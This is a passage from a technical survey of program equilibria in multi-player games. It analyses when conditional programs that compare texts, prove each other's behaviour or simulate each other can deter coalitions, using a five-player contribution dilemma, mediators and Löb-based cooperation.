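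Now suppose that player 1's program can calculate how the pair will behave, including the odds of any coin flip. Player 2's expected payoff when player 1 takes from player 2, plus player 3's expected payoff when player 1 takes from player 3, equals the pair's total minus 6. That total is at most 16, so the two payoffs sum to at most 10, and at least one of them is at most 5. Player 1's program can therefore always find a victim who ends up below 6. No other coalition threatens full cooperation, so full cooperation belongs to the alpha core.

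This protection can fail if the pair tosses its coin before submitting its programs, as it could against Tennenholtz's program. Player 1's program can then predict what the submitted programs will do, but it cannot respond to the odds the pair used to choose them, so both members can again come out ahead on average.

Prediction may also fail because the deviators' programs try to predict the outsiders' programs in turn, which starts the regress that text comparison avoids. The outsiders' programs could then return to a fixed reply and lose only the extra protection that prediction gave them.

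If the outsiders can share a hidden draw, programs can sustain every outcome in the beta core against any coalition that submits one definite set of programs. If an outcome is outside the alpha core, some coalition has a joint strategy that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. No programs can sustain that outcome if the coalition can randomise jointly, because it can submit programs that play this strategy without reading the others. In the five-player dilemma the alpha and beta cores coincide, because keeping is the outsiders' harshest reply to anything a coalition does.

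### The same condition in repeated games

Aumann came to these ideas by studying repeated games. In a one-shot game, a coalition may gain from a deviation because the others cannot respond. If the game continues, the others can retaliate in later rounds. In 1959 he proved that the payoffs a group can sustain in this way are exactly those that satisfy a condition on a single round.

*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) restates the theorem that the payoffs from acceptable outcomes of a game are the same as the payoffs from strong equilibria of its supergame. An outcome is acceptable if, for every coalition, the other players can prevent its members from all getting more than the outcome gives them. The supergame repeats the original game infinitely many times, and each player's payoff is the long-run average. The 1961 paper identifies the set of payoffs from acceptable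 outcomes as the beta core.

Beta is the right notion here because a deviating coalition takes the other players' strategies as given. After any history, it can calculate the probabilities of their next actions and choose its own moves accordingly. The punishers have seen only past rounds, so they cannot react to the current move. The same is true of programs that compare texts, except that they punish immediately, without needing a second round.

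The 1960 paper also includes a two-player game in which only a lottery is acceptable. Player 1 can stop the game, which pays 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or let player 2 decide who gets 6 and who gets nothing. Player 1 can guarantee 2 by stopping, and player 2 can guarantee 1, so neither accepts getting nothing. Stopping is also unacceptable, because both players average 3 if player 1 continues and player 2 gives each of them the 6 half the time. Aumann remarks that player 2 could announce a plan to alternate instead of tossing a coin, since the purpose is to share the payoff and not to hide anything. A one-shot program game is played only once, so player 2's program would have to choose at random.

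Not every game has an acceptable outcome, and if it has none, its supergame has no strong equilibrium either.

### Mediators that play for whoever asks them

Research on mediators gives the closest published results for one-shot games. A mediator is a trusted party that offers to play on the players' behalf, and anyone who declines plays directly.

In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues formally define a mediated equilibrium. For every set T of players who might delegate, the mediator publishes a probability distribution over the joint actions of T. Each player then either delegates to the mediator or picks an action. If exactly the players in T delegate, the mediator draws their actions from the distribution for T. Delegation by everyone is a mediated equilibrium if no player can gain by picking their own action while all the others delegate.

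In one example, n jobs must each use one of two machines, and every player wants to minimise their own job's delay. The left machine always delays each job by 1 + ε, slightly more than 1. The right machine causes no delay unless all n jobs use it, in which case it delays each by 1. Each player prefers the right machine whatever the others do, so they all use it and each job is delayed by 1. A mediator can instead send one randomly chosen job to the left machine and the rest to the right, which lowers everyone's expected delay to (1 + ε)/n. If anyone declines to use the mediator, it sends all the remaining jobs to the right, so a lone deviator faces a delay of at least 1.

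This mediator also deters coalitions. When several players decline, the best they can do is send one of their own jobs to the left machine, at a total cost of 1 + ε. All n players shared that cost before the deviation, but now the coalition bears it alone, so its members cannot all be better off.

Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced strong mediated equilibrium in 2006 and developed it in a 2009 article. They proposed it because strong equilibria rarely exist in ordinary games. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the game in which players choose whether to delegate to a mediator. Davis and colleagues use a theorem by Monderer and Tennenholtz about mediated equilibria that withstand coalitions. The theorem implies that a mediated equilibrium can achieve the highest possible total payoff in every symmetric game, where all players have the same actions and only their roles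 distinguish them. The mediator randomises among the best outcomes so that every player expects an equal share.

In a symmetric game with six players, such a lottery can withstand a coalition of three. The following argument for this is a derivation, not their proof. Suppose three players could guarantee themselves more than half of the best possible total. The other three could use the same strategy at the same time, and all six would then get more than the best possible total, which is impossible. So a coalition of three can guarantee itself at most half. By the minimax theorem, the other three players have a randomised joint reply that holds the coalition to at most half, so at least one of its members gets no more than an equal share.

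The argument works for any coalition size that divides the number of players. With six players, it rules out gains by coalitions of one, two, three or six, but does not settle whether coalitions of four or five can gain. It covers every coalition of up to three players only if the number of players is a multiple of six, and every coalition of up to four only if it is a multiple of twelve. In the five-player dilemma, it covers only single players and the full group. Coalitions of two, three and four also fail there, but because of the game's particular payoffs rather than symmetry alone.

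Symmetry matters even when only one player might deviate. Davis and colleagues find that with two jobs of different sizes, and delays proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can cost about 1.21 times the optimum, because a player who would do better alone than under the optimal plan will decline to delegate. The same obstacle applies to two programs that share a random draw, since they must also give each player at least the minimax level.

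### How much the mediator knows

Some mediators observe only which players have declined to use them, while others also observe what those players do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Routing Mediators*, compared mediators that have different information and found a natural class that can implement fair and efficient outcomes in a way that is stable against coalitions. Their work was motivated by computer networks, where a router can observe the traffic passing through it.

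*Mediators and Truthful Voting*, by Peleg and Procaccia, connects Aumann's two notions to what a mediator knows about a deviation. A simple mediator knows only which players have deviated, while an informed mediator also knows their actions. An outcome is a simple mediated equilibrium if, for every coalition, the remaining players have a single reply that leaves at least one coalition member no better off, whatever the coalition does. In an informed mediated equilibrium, the reply may depend on the coalition's actions.

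An outcome is in the beta core exactly when it is the outcome of a simple mediated equilibrium, and in the alpha core exactly when it is the outcome of an informed mediated equilibrium. This theorem does not allow randomisation, so it avoids the problem of a coalition that tosses a coin before it submits its programs.

Peleg and Procaccia apply their analysis to voting. A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that any voting rule that can choose among three or more options will sometimes give a voter a reason to lie, unless one voter dictates the result. Peleg and Procaccia ask whether the threat of retaliatory votes can prevent this.

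The mediator can often deter a single liar. In the first example, three voters rank five options, with 4 points for first place down to 0 for last. Option b wins with 9 points, against 8 for option a. Voter 1 prefers a and can make it win by falsely ranking b last. But if the mediator responds by putting option e first on the other two ballots, then e wins, which is everyone's last choice. If voter 1 knows this will happen, it does better by telling the truth.

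Coalitions are harder to deter. In another example, five voters each name one option. Option a wins with two votes, and three other options get one each. The three losing voters all prefer b to a, so they agree to vote for b. The two remaining voters cannot stop b from winning, whatever they or their mediator know.

The paper's main theorems describe voting rules without this weakness. The designer first specifies which sets of options each coalition can enforce. This allocation of power must be stable, meaning that its core is never empty. It must also be maximal, meaning that if a coalition cannot confine the result to some set of options, the remaining voters can keep the result out of that set. If the rule always chooses from the core, truthful voting is a simple mediated equilibrium whatever the voters' preferences. Maximality makes the alpha and beta notions coincide, so the mediator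 does not need to see the deviators' ballots.

Elimination rules have this property. The designer gives each option a weight, and the weights add up to one more than the number of voters. With five voters and three options, each option could have a weight of 2. Two voters who rank an option last strike it out, two others strike out whichever of the remaining two they like less, and the last option wins. So any two voters can veto one option, and any four can impose one.

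Another theorem does not need maximality but does need an informed mediator. Each voter submits a ranking and an integer, and the sum of the integers determines which option in the core is chosen. Under one such rule, only the whole electorate can impose a result, so the core contains every option that no other option beats in every voter's ranking.

If a coalition lies under that rule, a single honest voter can restore the original winner by ranking it first, which keeps it in the core, and submitting the integer that selects it. The voter's mediator needs the integers on everyone else's ballots to choose that integer, so a simple mediator could not carry out this punishment.

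All of these mediators need to know the players' true preferences in advance, since a punishment has to leave at least one coalition member no better off. The programs in the general condition above have the same limitation, because replies written for the wrong payoffs may not punish anyone.

### How programs differ from a mediator

Matching programs can copy a mediator's rule for responding to each group of deviators without requiring everyone to trust a single party, as a mediator does. The players still need assurance that each program runs exactly as submitted. Separate programs also need a shared source of randomness to randomize their actions jointly, which a mediator can do on its own.

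A mediator can identify its clients because they have chosen to delegate to it, whereas programs must identify deviators from each other's texts and can get this wrong. The arguments above assume exact text comparison, which never mistakes a changed program for an original. Looser tests may fail to detect a deviator.

Deviators also have more options in a program game than in a game with a mediator, where a player who declines the mediator's offer just chooses an action. A deviating program can read the texts of the outsiders and its partners before it acts, so the coalition can tailor its plan to the punishment.

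### When no outcome is safe

The core may be empty, as it is when any two of three players can take a whole prize. If even the alpha core is empty, no strong program equilibrium exists, because for every outcome some coalition has a plan that benefits all its members whatever programs the outsiders use. If only the beta core is empty, programs that compare texts cannot make any outcome stable, but programs that predict the deviators' behaviour might.

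In a symmetric game where coalitions can divide their totals freely, the core is non-empty exactly when no coalition has a higher value per player than the grand coalition. An equal division is then in the core, because no coalition can give all its members more. If a smaller coalition does have a higher value per player, then however the grand coalition divides its total, the players with the lowest payoffs can form a coalition of that smaller size and do better. Suppose three of five players could secure 1.5 each, but all five together could secure only 1.3 each. Under any division, the three players with the lowest payoffs would get at most 3.9 between them, and they could secure 4.5 by leaving.

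The five-player dilemma passes this test because a contribution benefits more members as the coalition grows. Games tend to fail it when a small group can capture most of the gains and extra members only reduce each member's share. Better programs cannot help there, because they change how the outsiders reply but not what the coalition can secure against the harshest reply.

Changing the payoffs can deter joint deviations. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which players commit before the game to give up part of their payoff if they choose less cooperative actions. With suitable contracts, joint cooperation becomes a strong equilibrium, and any joint deviation lowers the coalition's total payoff even though the outsiders keep cooperating.

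In the five-player dilemma, a penalty of slightly more than 0.6 for keeping would be enough to deter every coalition. A keeper can earn at most 2.6, which the penalty reduces to less than 2.0, and no coalition can profit without at least one keeper. The penalty does not require any player to read code or punish another, but someone outside the game has to collect it.

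## Checking which conditional programs a coalition can exploit

Where nobody can collect a penalty, the outsiders' programs can deter a coalition only if they detect its deviation, which depends on the test each program applies to the others. Exact text comparison detects every change, including harmless ones, so programmers have good reason to want a less strict test. In the five-player dilemma, some less strict tests are safe against every coalition, while others fail against a single defector. The figures for that dilemma are derived from its payoff rule at m = 0.4, not taken from published papers.

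### How large a profitable coalition can be

Suppose a coalition of s players keeps while all n − s outsiders go on contributing. Each member earns 1 + m(n − s), compared with mn under full contribution. Each gains 1 − ms, so the coalition profits only if s is below 1/m. At m = 0.4 the limit is 2.5. A lone defector gains 0.6, two defectors gain 0.2 each, and three lose 0.2 each. The gain doesn't depend on n, so a pair would also be the largest profitable coalition among 500 players.

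A larger coalition, with s above 1/m, cannot gain by having only some of its members keep. Each contribution raises the coalition's total, so the total is highest when every member contributes, and that only matches what they earned before. A test therefore only has to deter single players and pairs.

A coalition can be deterred even if only some outsiders react. A keeper earns 1 + 0.4c when c other players contribute, which exceeds 2.0 only if c is at least three. A lone keeper therefore earns less than 2.0 if two of the other four players stop contributing, and two keepers each earn less than 2.0 if one of the three outsiders stops.

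### Counting changed texts

The text-comparing unanimity program is safe against every coalition. But one extra space in one player's text makes all five programs keep, which lowers the total from 10.0 to 5.0 even though nobody meant to defect.

A list of approved texts would help. If every program on the list keeps whenever it finds an unlisted text, the list is as safe against coalitions as exact comparison. But the players have to agree on the list beforehand, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that all the reasoning about whom to trust then happens outside the programs.

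Programs could instead react only to certain numbers of changes. The earlier program that keeps if exactly one other text differs lets a pair of defectors earn 2.2 each. It also lets one player defect with the help of an accomplice who only adds a space to their program. The three outsiders then each find two texts that differ from their own, so they contribute. The accomplice's program finds four, so it contributes too, and the defector earns 2.6. The result is the same if the space is a typing error, so one player's mistake can let another profit by defecting alone.

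A program that contributes if at least three of the other four texts match its own is meant to tolerate one changed text, but it also tolerates a defection. The four remaining programs each find three matches and contribute, and the defector earns 2.6, so five copies are not even a program equilibrium. The test also handles the extra space badly, because the altered program finds no matches, keeps, and earns 2.6 by accident.

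Once one player has defected, no other player gains by defecting too. A second defector would leave each remaining program with only two matches, so they would all keep, and the second defector's payoff would fall from 1.6 to 1.0. The threshold therefore allows only one free rider, and all five players would like to be that player. If the programs required only two matches, two players could defect together and earn 2.2 each.

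### Proving what another program will do

Counting fails because a changed text may or may not belong to a defector. Barasz and colleagues study programs that examine an opponent's behaviour instead of its text. Their FairBot, written for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

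The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if the other provably does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The model-checking approach of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looks for outcomes that satisfy every program's conditions, and often finds several or none. With proofs, two FairBots always cooperate. When Critch and colleagues put a version of the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection.

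The reason is Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if statement A is provable, then A is true", then it can prove A itself. The argument also works for five programs, each of which contributes if it can prove that all the others contribute:

1. Let A be the statement that all five players contribute.
2. If A were provable, the system could also prove that each individual player contributes.
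3. Every program would then find the proofs it needs, so all five would contribute and A would be true.
4. The system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it can prove "if A is provable, then A is true".
5. By Löb's theorem it can prove A, and all five programs contribute.

This argument does not require the programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems that share a suitable common core. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, treats the theorem as a proof of concept because programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot.

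### A ring of proofs

Five programs need 20 proofs if each checks all the others, but only five if they check each other in a ring. Player 1's program contributes if it can prove that player 2's program does, player 2's program checks player 3's in the same way, and so on until player 5's program checks player 1's. Löb's theorem again leads all five to contribute, because a proof that everyone contributes would give each program the proof it needs about the next one.

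If one player defects, every player in the ring ends up keeping. For example, if player 5 keeps, player 4's program cannot prove otherwise, so it keeps too. Player 3's program then keeps because player 4's does, and the same happens to players 2 and 1, so player 5 earns 1.0.

But only player 4's program checks player 5's. If those two deviate together, player 4 can submit a program that always contributes. Player 3's program proves this and contributes, and so do the programs of players 2 and 1. Player 5 keeps and earns 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, while player 4 earns 1.6. Together they earn 4.2 instead of 4.0.

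Player 4 loses 0.4 and player 5 gains 0.6, so both come out ahead if player 5 pays player 4 more than 0.4 and less than 0.6. Without a payment, player 4 has no reason to help. Taking turns would not solve this, because if player 4 keeps instead, player 3's program detects this and the outsiders all keep. The ring is therefore a strong equilibrium when players cannot transfer payoffs, but not when they can.

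The accomplice has to be the player whose program checks the defector's. If player 3 always contributes and player 5 keeps, player 4's program still keeps. Player 5 then earns 2.2 and player 3 earns 1.2, a total of only 3.4.

Requiring every program to prove that the next two players contribute, instead of only the next one, prevents this exploit. Player 5 would then need both player 3 and player 4 as accomplices. Player 5 would earn 2.6 and the accomplices 1.6 each, for a total of 5.8, which is less than the 6.0 the three earned before deviating. With only one accomplice, none of the outsiders would contribute.

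The same reasoning shows that, for other values of m, each program should check the next w programs in the ring, where w + 1 is at least 1/m. Outsiders contribute despite a keeper only if w accomplices in a row separate them from it. A coalition with fewer than 1/m members does not have that many accomplices, and one with at least 1/m members cannot raise its total. At m = 0.4, two checks per program are enough for any number of players. At m = 0.05, each program needs 19 checks because much larger coalitions can profit from defecting.

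### Proving that everyone else contributes

If each program checks all the others, the players' positions do not matter. When a coalition deviates and some outsider still contributes, that outsider's program has proved that everyone else contributes. Because the proof system is sound, everyone does contribute, and each coalition member earns exactly 2.0. If no outsider contributes, the members earn at most 1.6 each on average. The coalition cannot raise its total in either case, so side payments cannot make deviating profitable.

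Clever programming does not help a coalition either, because the argument relies only on the truth of what the outsiders prove. A coalition could write programs too complicated for anyone to analyse, but the outsiders would find no proof and keep. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it rewards players for cooperating in a way that others can verify. The drawback is that honest players with unreadable programs also miss out on cooperation. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

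Players can sometimes gain by randomising. Suppose each program always contributes if it can prove that every other player contributes with a probability of at least 0.9. One player can then gain 0.06 by lowering their own probability from 1 to 0.9, and two players who both do this gain 0.02 each. Critch and colleagues describe a two-player program that contributes only with the probability it demands from its opponent. Using the same rule in the five-player dilemma removes the gain from contributing less, but everyone earns 1.9 instead of 2.0. A coalition of three or more could still gain slightly by contributing more, which would also benefit the outsiders.

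The proof test also accepts programs that always contribute, which can gradually weaken the test. Switching to such a program changes nobody's payoff at first. If two of the five players have switched, a lone keeper still earns only 1.8, but if three have switched, a keeper among the other two earns 2.2.

Duclaux and colleagues find a similar drift in two-player simulations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Most randomly initialized populations ended as a mix of proof-based programs and programs that always cooperate. These programs all cooperate with one another, but defectors can exploit the ones that always cooperate.

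Barasz and colleagues propose a stricter program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators. A similar requirement would not necessarily repair the five-player ring. Player 4 could submit a program that contributes only while the three outsiders' texts stay unchanged. This program would keep if an outsider switched to always keeping, as the stricter test requires, but it would still contribute if player 5 kept.

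### What changes when the search for proofs has a limit

Because real programs cannot search forever, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch and colleagues use this approach to show that two programs that each defect unless they find a proof that the other cooperates will both cooperate if they search through long enough proofs. The argument extends to five programs because a short proof that all five contribute needs only a few more lines to become the proof that each program is looking for.

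The limit on the proof search affects whether the programs cooperate, but not whether a coalition can exploit them, because a shorter search finds fewer proofs but never a false one. If the limit is too low, all five programs keep and earn 1.0 each. Critch and colleagues note that the search can end almost at once if the programs try the right proof first.

A program that contributes unless it can prove that somebody keeps is much less safe. If it can check only short proofs, it fails to detect even obvious defectors. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program that checks proofs of at most ten characters cooperates with one that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. A lone keeper facing four such programs in the five-player dilemma earns 2.6.

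Raising the limit does not fix this test. Löb's theorem now works in the opposite direction, because a proof that everyone keeps would make everyone keep. Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of the two-player version defect against each other once the limit is high enough, and the same argument applies to five. A test that treats others as cooperating unless proven otherwise therefore either allows a lone defector or produces no cooperation at all.

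Duclaux and colleagues show that, in their proof system, the cautious program exploits the trusting program however long both of them search. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the trusting program cooperates.

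A program with a limited search can also fail to recognise an honest partner. Suppose one program contributes only because its own search for some proof failed. Other programs then have to prove that the search failed, which can take a longer proof than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make it false, so a sound system has none and the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within k symbols, there would be a short proof that the program defects, which is impossible. How much longer these proofs have to be is an open question. In the five-player dilemma, cooperation could be lost because outsiders that find no proof keep rather than contribute.

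### Simulating one other player

A program that cannot analyse another program may still be able to run it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) uses this idea for two-player games. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one cooperates immediately, so the process ends with probability 1.

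This fails if a program simulates several opponents, because each simulation starts several more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that three such programs, each simulating the other two, halt with probability at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below ½. At ε = 0.1, this bound is about 11%, and five programs that each simulate the other four would halt about 10% of the time.

One solution is for each program to simulate only one other player. Cooper and colleagues show that in a three-player dilemma where each program copies one randomly chosen opponent, no single player gains by deviating if ε is at most ⅓. They also mention a ring in which each program simulates the next. In the five-player dilemma, a ring of simulations has the same weakness as a ring of proofs, because an accomplice who always contributes can hide the defector from everyone else.

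Random choice removes this weakness at the same cost of one simulation per program. Suppose s players always keep and each outsider copies a random opponent. Let p be the probability that an outsider keeps. Of the four players an outsider might simulate, s always keep and 4 − s are other outsiders, who keep with probability p. Therefore

p = (1 − ε) × [s/4 + (4 − s)p/4], which gives p = (1 − ε)s / [s + ε(4 − s)].

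At ε = 0.1, outsiders keep with probability 0.69 when one player defects and 0.82 when two do. On average, a lone defector earns 1.49 and each member of a defecting pair earns 1.22. If one member of the pair contributes as an accomplice, the probability that outsiders keep falls to 0.41. The defector then earns 2.11 and the accomplice 1.11, for a total of 3.22, so no payment between them can make both better off.

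No coalition gains if ε is at most about 0.29. Deviators gain nothing extra by randomising, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action. In the ring, a defector knows whom to recruit, but with random copying one accomplice is not enough, because any outsider might run the defector's program.

### Simulating everyone

Copying one player does not work if the outsiders need to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues therefore designed programs that can simulate everyone and still halt. Each program treats the one-shot game as a round in an imaginary repeated game. To set the number of earlier rounds, it reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first number below ε.

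If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program in each earlier round, giving each one the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. It then chooses an action based on what everyone did in those rounds. Each simulated program is in an earlier round than the program simulating it, so the process must end. A simulated program cannot determine how many rounds follow its own, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated. The number of simulations grows quickly, but programs can avoid most of the work by storing and reusing results.

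If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax level, including payoffs that require coordinated random choices. The result is weaker if the programs read separate sequences. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action. The five-player dilemma is such a game because a player receives 1 for keeping plus 0.4 for each contribution.

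In their example of a failure with separate sequences, three pirates share 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9.

With separate random sequences, the two loyal pirates may notice a defection at different times and so fail to hire the lawyer together. Pirate 1 can then defect with probability ¾ and expect a payoff above 10, whichever punishment the others use. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game. In the five-player dilemma, separate sequences are enough because each outsider's decision to keep hurts a defector regardless of what the others do.

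These theorems address only whether one player can gain by submitting a different program, and the link to repeated games assumes that at most one program is of another kind. The pirate game shows that the results do not extend to coalitions in general. With shared randomness, full cooperation is a program equilibrium of that game. But if pirates 1 and 2 defect together, they get 14 each whatever pirate 3 does, and no program can prevent this, because one pirate alone cannot bring in the lawyer.

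The five-player dilemma is harder for a coalition to exploit. Suppose each program contributes unless somebody kept in an earlier simulated round. With shared randomness, the first round in which a coalition keeps is the real one with probability ε. In that case, a lone defector gains 0.6, and each of two defectors gains 0.2. Otherwise, the outsiders keep because of the earlier defection, and each deviator loses at least 1.0. If one of a pair contributes, their average loss is still at least 1.0. A lone defector therefore loses in expectation if ε is below 0.625, and a pair loses if ε is below about 0.83.

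The same limits hold with separate sequences. An outsider who simulates earlier rounds sees a particular defector keep at least as often as that defector really does. Two defectors can use the outsider's random numbers to make their defections coincide, so the outsider catches both or neither, but this does not help them enough to make defection worthwhile.

These calculations assume that all the programs halt. Two deviators could submit programs that simulate each other endlessly, and any outsider who ran either of them would never finish. The outsiders could guard against this by setting a time limit and keeping if a simulation exceeds it, but they would also punish honest but slow programs.

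Simulation also fails if programs can recognise it. Two deviators who contribute in simulations but keep in the real game earn 2.2 each, and a lone deviator who does the same earns 2.6. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-player games, if each player can make their program take any action without changing what the other program observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without programs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

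### What tolerance costs

A test can accept differently written programs without letting coalitions exploit it, as long as it accepts them based on what they do. Counting matching texts fails because it allows a changed program without checking whether that program contributes. Proofs avoid this problem, but they exclude programs too hard to analyse. Simulation can accept unreadable programs, but it works only if they behave in the real game as they do when simulated.

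Checking fewer programs saves effort but may let a defector go undetected with another program's help. The number of checks a program can skip depends on 1/m. If only pairs can profit from defecting, two checks per program are enough, but if larger coalitions can profit, each program has to check more of the others.

The table compares the tests in the five-player dilemma. Gains are relative to the 2.0 that each player earns when everyone contributes.

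| Each program contributes if | Smallest coalition that gains | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All texts are identical | None | – |
| The number of other texts that differ is not exactly one | 2 | 0.2 each |
| At least three of the other four texts match | 1 | 0.6 |
| It proves that the next player in a ring contributes | 2, with a side payment | 0.2 in total |
| It proves that the next two players in a ring contribute | None | – |
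| It proves that all the others contribute | None | – |
| It finds no proof that anyone keeps, after a very short search | 1 | 0.6 |
| A randomly chosen player contributes in simulation (ε up to 0.29) | None | – |
| Nobody keeps in any earlier simulated round (ε up to 0.62) | None | – |
| The others contribute in simulations that they can recognise | 1 | 0.6 |

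## Checking whether the deviating coalition would hold together

A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand agreements to deviate together that the members would keep. Bernheim and colleagues had in mind players who cannot make binding commitments, but submitting a program is a commitment. Coalition members can write programs that make breaking the agreement unprofitable, and outsiders can write programs that reward anyone who breaks it. No published paper appears to work out either effect for program games, so the results below are derivations unless a source is named.

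### Programs that make a pact last

Without programs, universal keeping in the five-player dilemma is coalition-proof, because any agreement to contribute would break down. Now suppose all five players have submitted programs that always keep. They can switch together to the text-comparing unanimity program, which raises each player's payoff from 1.0 to 2.0. Five copies of that program are a strong equilibrium, so no group inside the coalition would gain by changing again. The agreement to switch is therefore self-enforcing, so universal keeping is not coalition-proof in the game with programs.

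Three players can do something similar without the other two by each submitting a program that contributes if the other two members' programs have the same text as its own, and otherwise keeps. They earn 1.2 each while the outsiders keep. A member who leaves alone earns at most 1.0, because the other two then keep. Two members who leave together earn at most 2.0 in total, so they cannot both earn more than 1.2.

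Programs can also prevent side deals within an agreement. In the earlier invented game where three players stay, join or cheat, having everyone stay was coalition-proof only because two players could cheat on an agreement to join. Suppose all three players submit programs that join if the three texts match and stay otherwise. If two players switch to programs that cheat, the third player's program stays, and everyone gets 1 instead of 2. The agreement to join now holds, so having everyone stay is no longer coalition-proof.

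Moreno and Wooders show that, with two players, an agreement is coalition-proof exactly when it is a correlated equilibrium and no other correlated equilibrium is better for both. They illustrate this with the game of Chicken. If both players hold back, each gets 6. If only one holds back, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get nothing. The players would leave an equilibrium that gives them 5 each on average for one that gives them 5.25. An agreement to both hold back and get 6 each would not last, because either player would break it to get 7.

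If both players use programs that hold back only when the two texts match, a payoff of 6 each is stable, because a player who deviates gets at most 2. The same reasoning applies to any two-player program game. Any outcome that both players prefer to an equilibrium gives each of them at least their minimax payoff, so by the folk theorems some pair of programs sustains it. Neither player would then gain by breaking an agreement to move to that outcome, so a two-player program equilibrium is coalition-proof only if it is also strong.

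A pact to defect may not need any such protection. Suppose every player's program contributes unless exactly one other program's text differs from its own. Two players who switch to always keeping earn 2.2 each. If one of them returns to the original program, the outsiders' programs detect only one changed text and keep, so the returning player earns 1.0. A member who instead contributes with some new program earns 1.6. Neither member gains by leaving the pact, so the original equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

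Duclaux and colleagues study how well partners need to know each other to sustain collusion. They model collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent is tempted to report the other. In experiments with a library of eight programs, they varied how much each program learned about its opponent. More information raised the highest level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also raised the level of cooperation that populations reached when successful programs became more common, except in narrow ranges where programs knew little. The experiments involve only the two colluding agents, so they don't test what happens when an outsider's program rewards an agent for reporting its partner.

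### Rewarding a member who breaks ranks

Suppose three players have 300 to divide. Each names a division, and if at least two name the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Any two players can therefore take the whole 300.

No set of programs for this game is a strong equilibrium, because the two lowest-paid players can always take the whole 300 and both gain.

An equal division can still be coalition-proof. All three players submit the same loyal program, whose text contains a switch set to "off". Turning the switch on produces a break-ranks program that is otherwise identical, so each version can recognise the other without storing a copy of it. Both versions follow these rules.

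| Programs submitted | Division named |
|---|---|
| Three loyal | 100 each |
| Two loyal, one of any other kind | 150 for each loyal player, 0 for the other |
| One loyal, one break-ranks, one of another kind | 100 for the loyal player, 200 for the break-ranks player, 0 for the other |
| One loyal, two break-ranks | 100 each |
| One loyal, two of other kinds | 100 each |

In the last case the two deviators can outvote the loyal program, so they get whatever they have agreed on. Three kinds of deviation need checking:

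- **One player:** The two loyal programs split the money between themselves, so the deviator gets 0.
- **Two players:** If only one of them changes programs, that player gets 0. If both change and exactly one breaks ranks, the other gets 0. If both break ranks, they get 100 each. Both can therefore gain only if neither breaks ranks. Their shares then add up to at most 300, so one of them gets 150 or less and could get 200 by switching to the break-ranks program.
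- **All three players:** They have only 300 to divide, so they cannot all get more than 100.

In any profitable pact, at least one member can gain by deviating alone, so the outcome of 100 each is both coalition-proof and semi-strong. The pair cannot remove this incentive by tossing a coin for the larger share before submitting their programs. At least one of them would still average 150 or less when both submit pact programs, and could get 200 by deviating.

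The reward is essential because, if the loyal program named 100 each against any two deviators, a pair could agree on 150 each and neither could do better by leaving. Any reward above 150 is enough to break up every pact. A reward of 200 also leaves the loyal player with the original 100.

For two players who have agreed on 150 each, the reward creates the following choice. The table shows what one of them gets.

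| | Partner keeps to the pact | Partner breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the pact | 150 | 0 |
| Break ranks | 200 | 100 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but conditional programs cannot solve it here, because the loyal program rewards a particular text rather than a particular action. If it instead rewarded any program that broke ranks when run, the pair could submit programs that keep to the pact if their texts match and break ranks otherwise. A member who left the pact would then cause the partner's program to break ranks too, and would get 100 instead of 150, so the pact would hold.

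The same method can protect very unequal divisions. The programs could specify any other division of the 300 in place of every "100 each" in the first table, even one that gives everything to player 1. Players 2 and 3 could agree to take 150 each, but either would then get 200 by breaking that agreement. Coalition-proofness therefore does not ensure a fair division, though it does rule out waste in this game, since all three players would abandon programs that left the money undivided.

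Rewards can create a coalition-proof equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. In the example that Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, players 1 and 2 can secure payoffs of 3 and 2 respectively, and so can players 2 and 3, or players 3 and 1. The player left out gets nothing.

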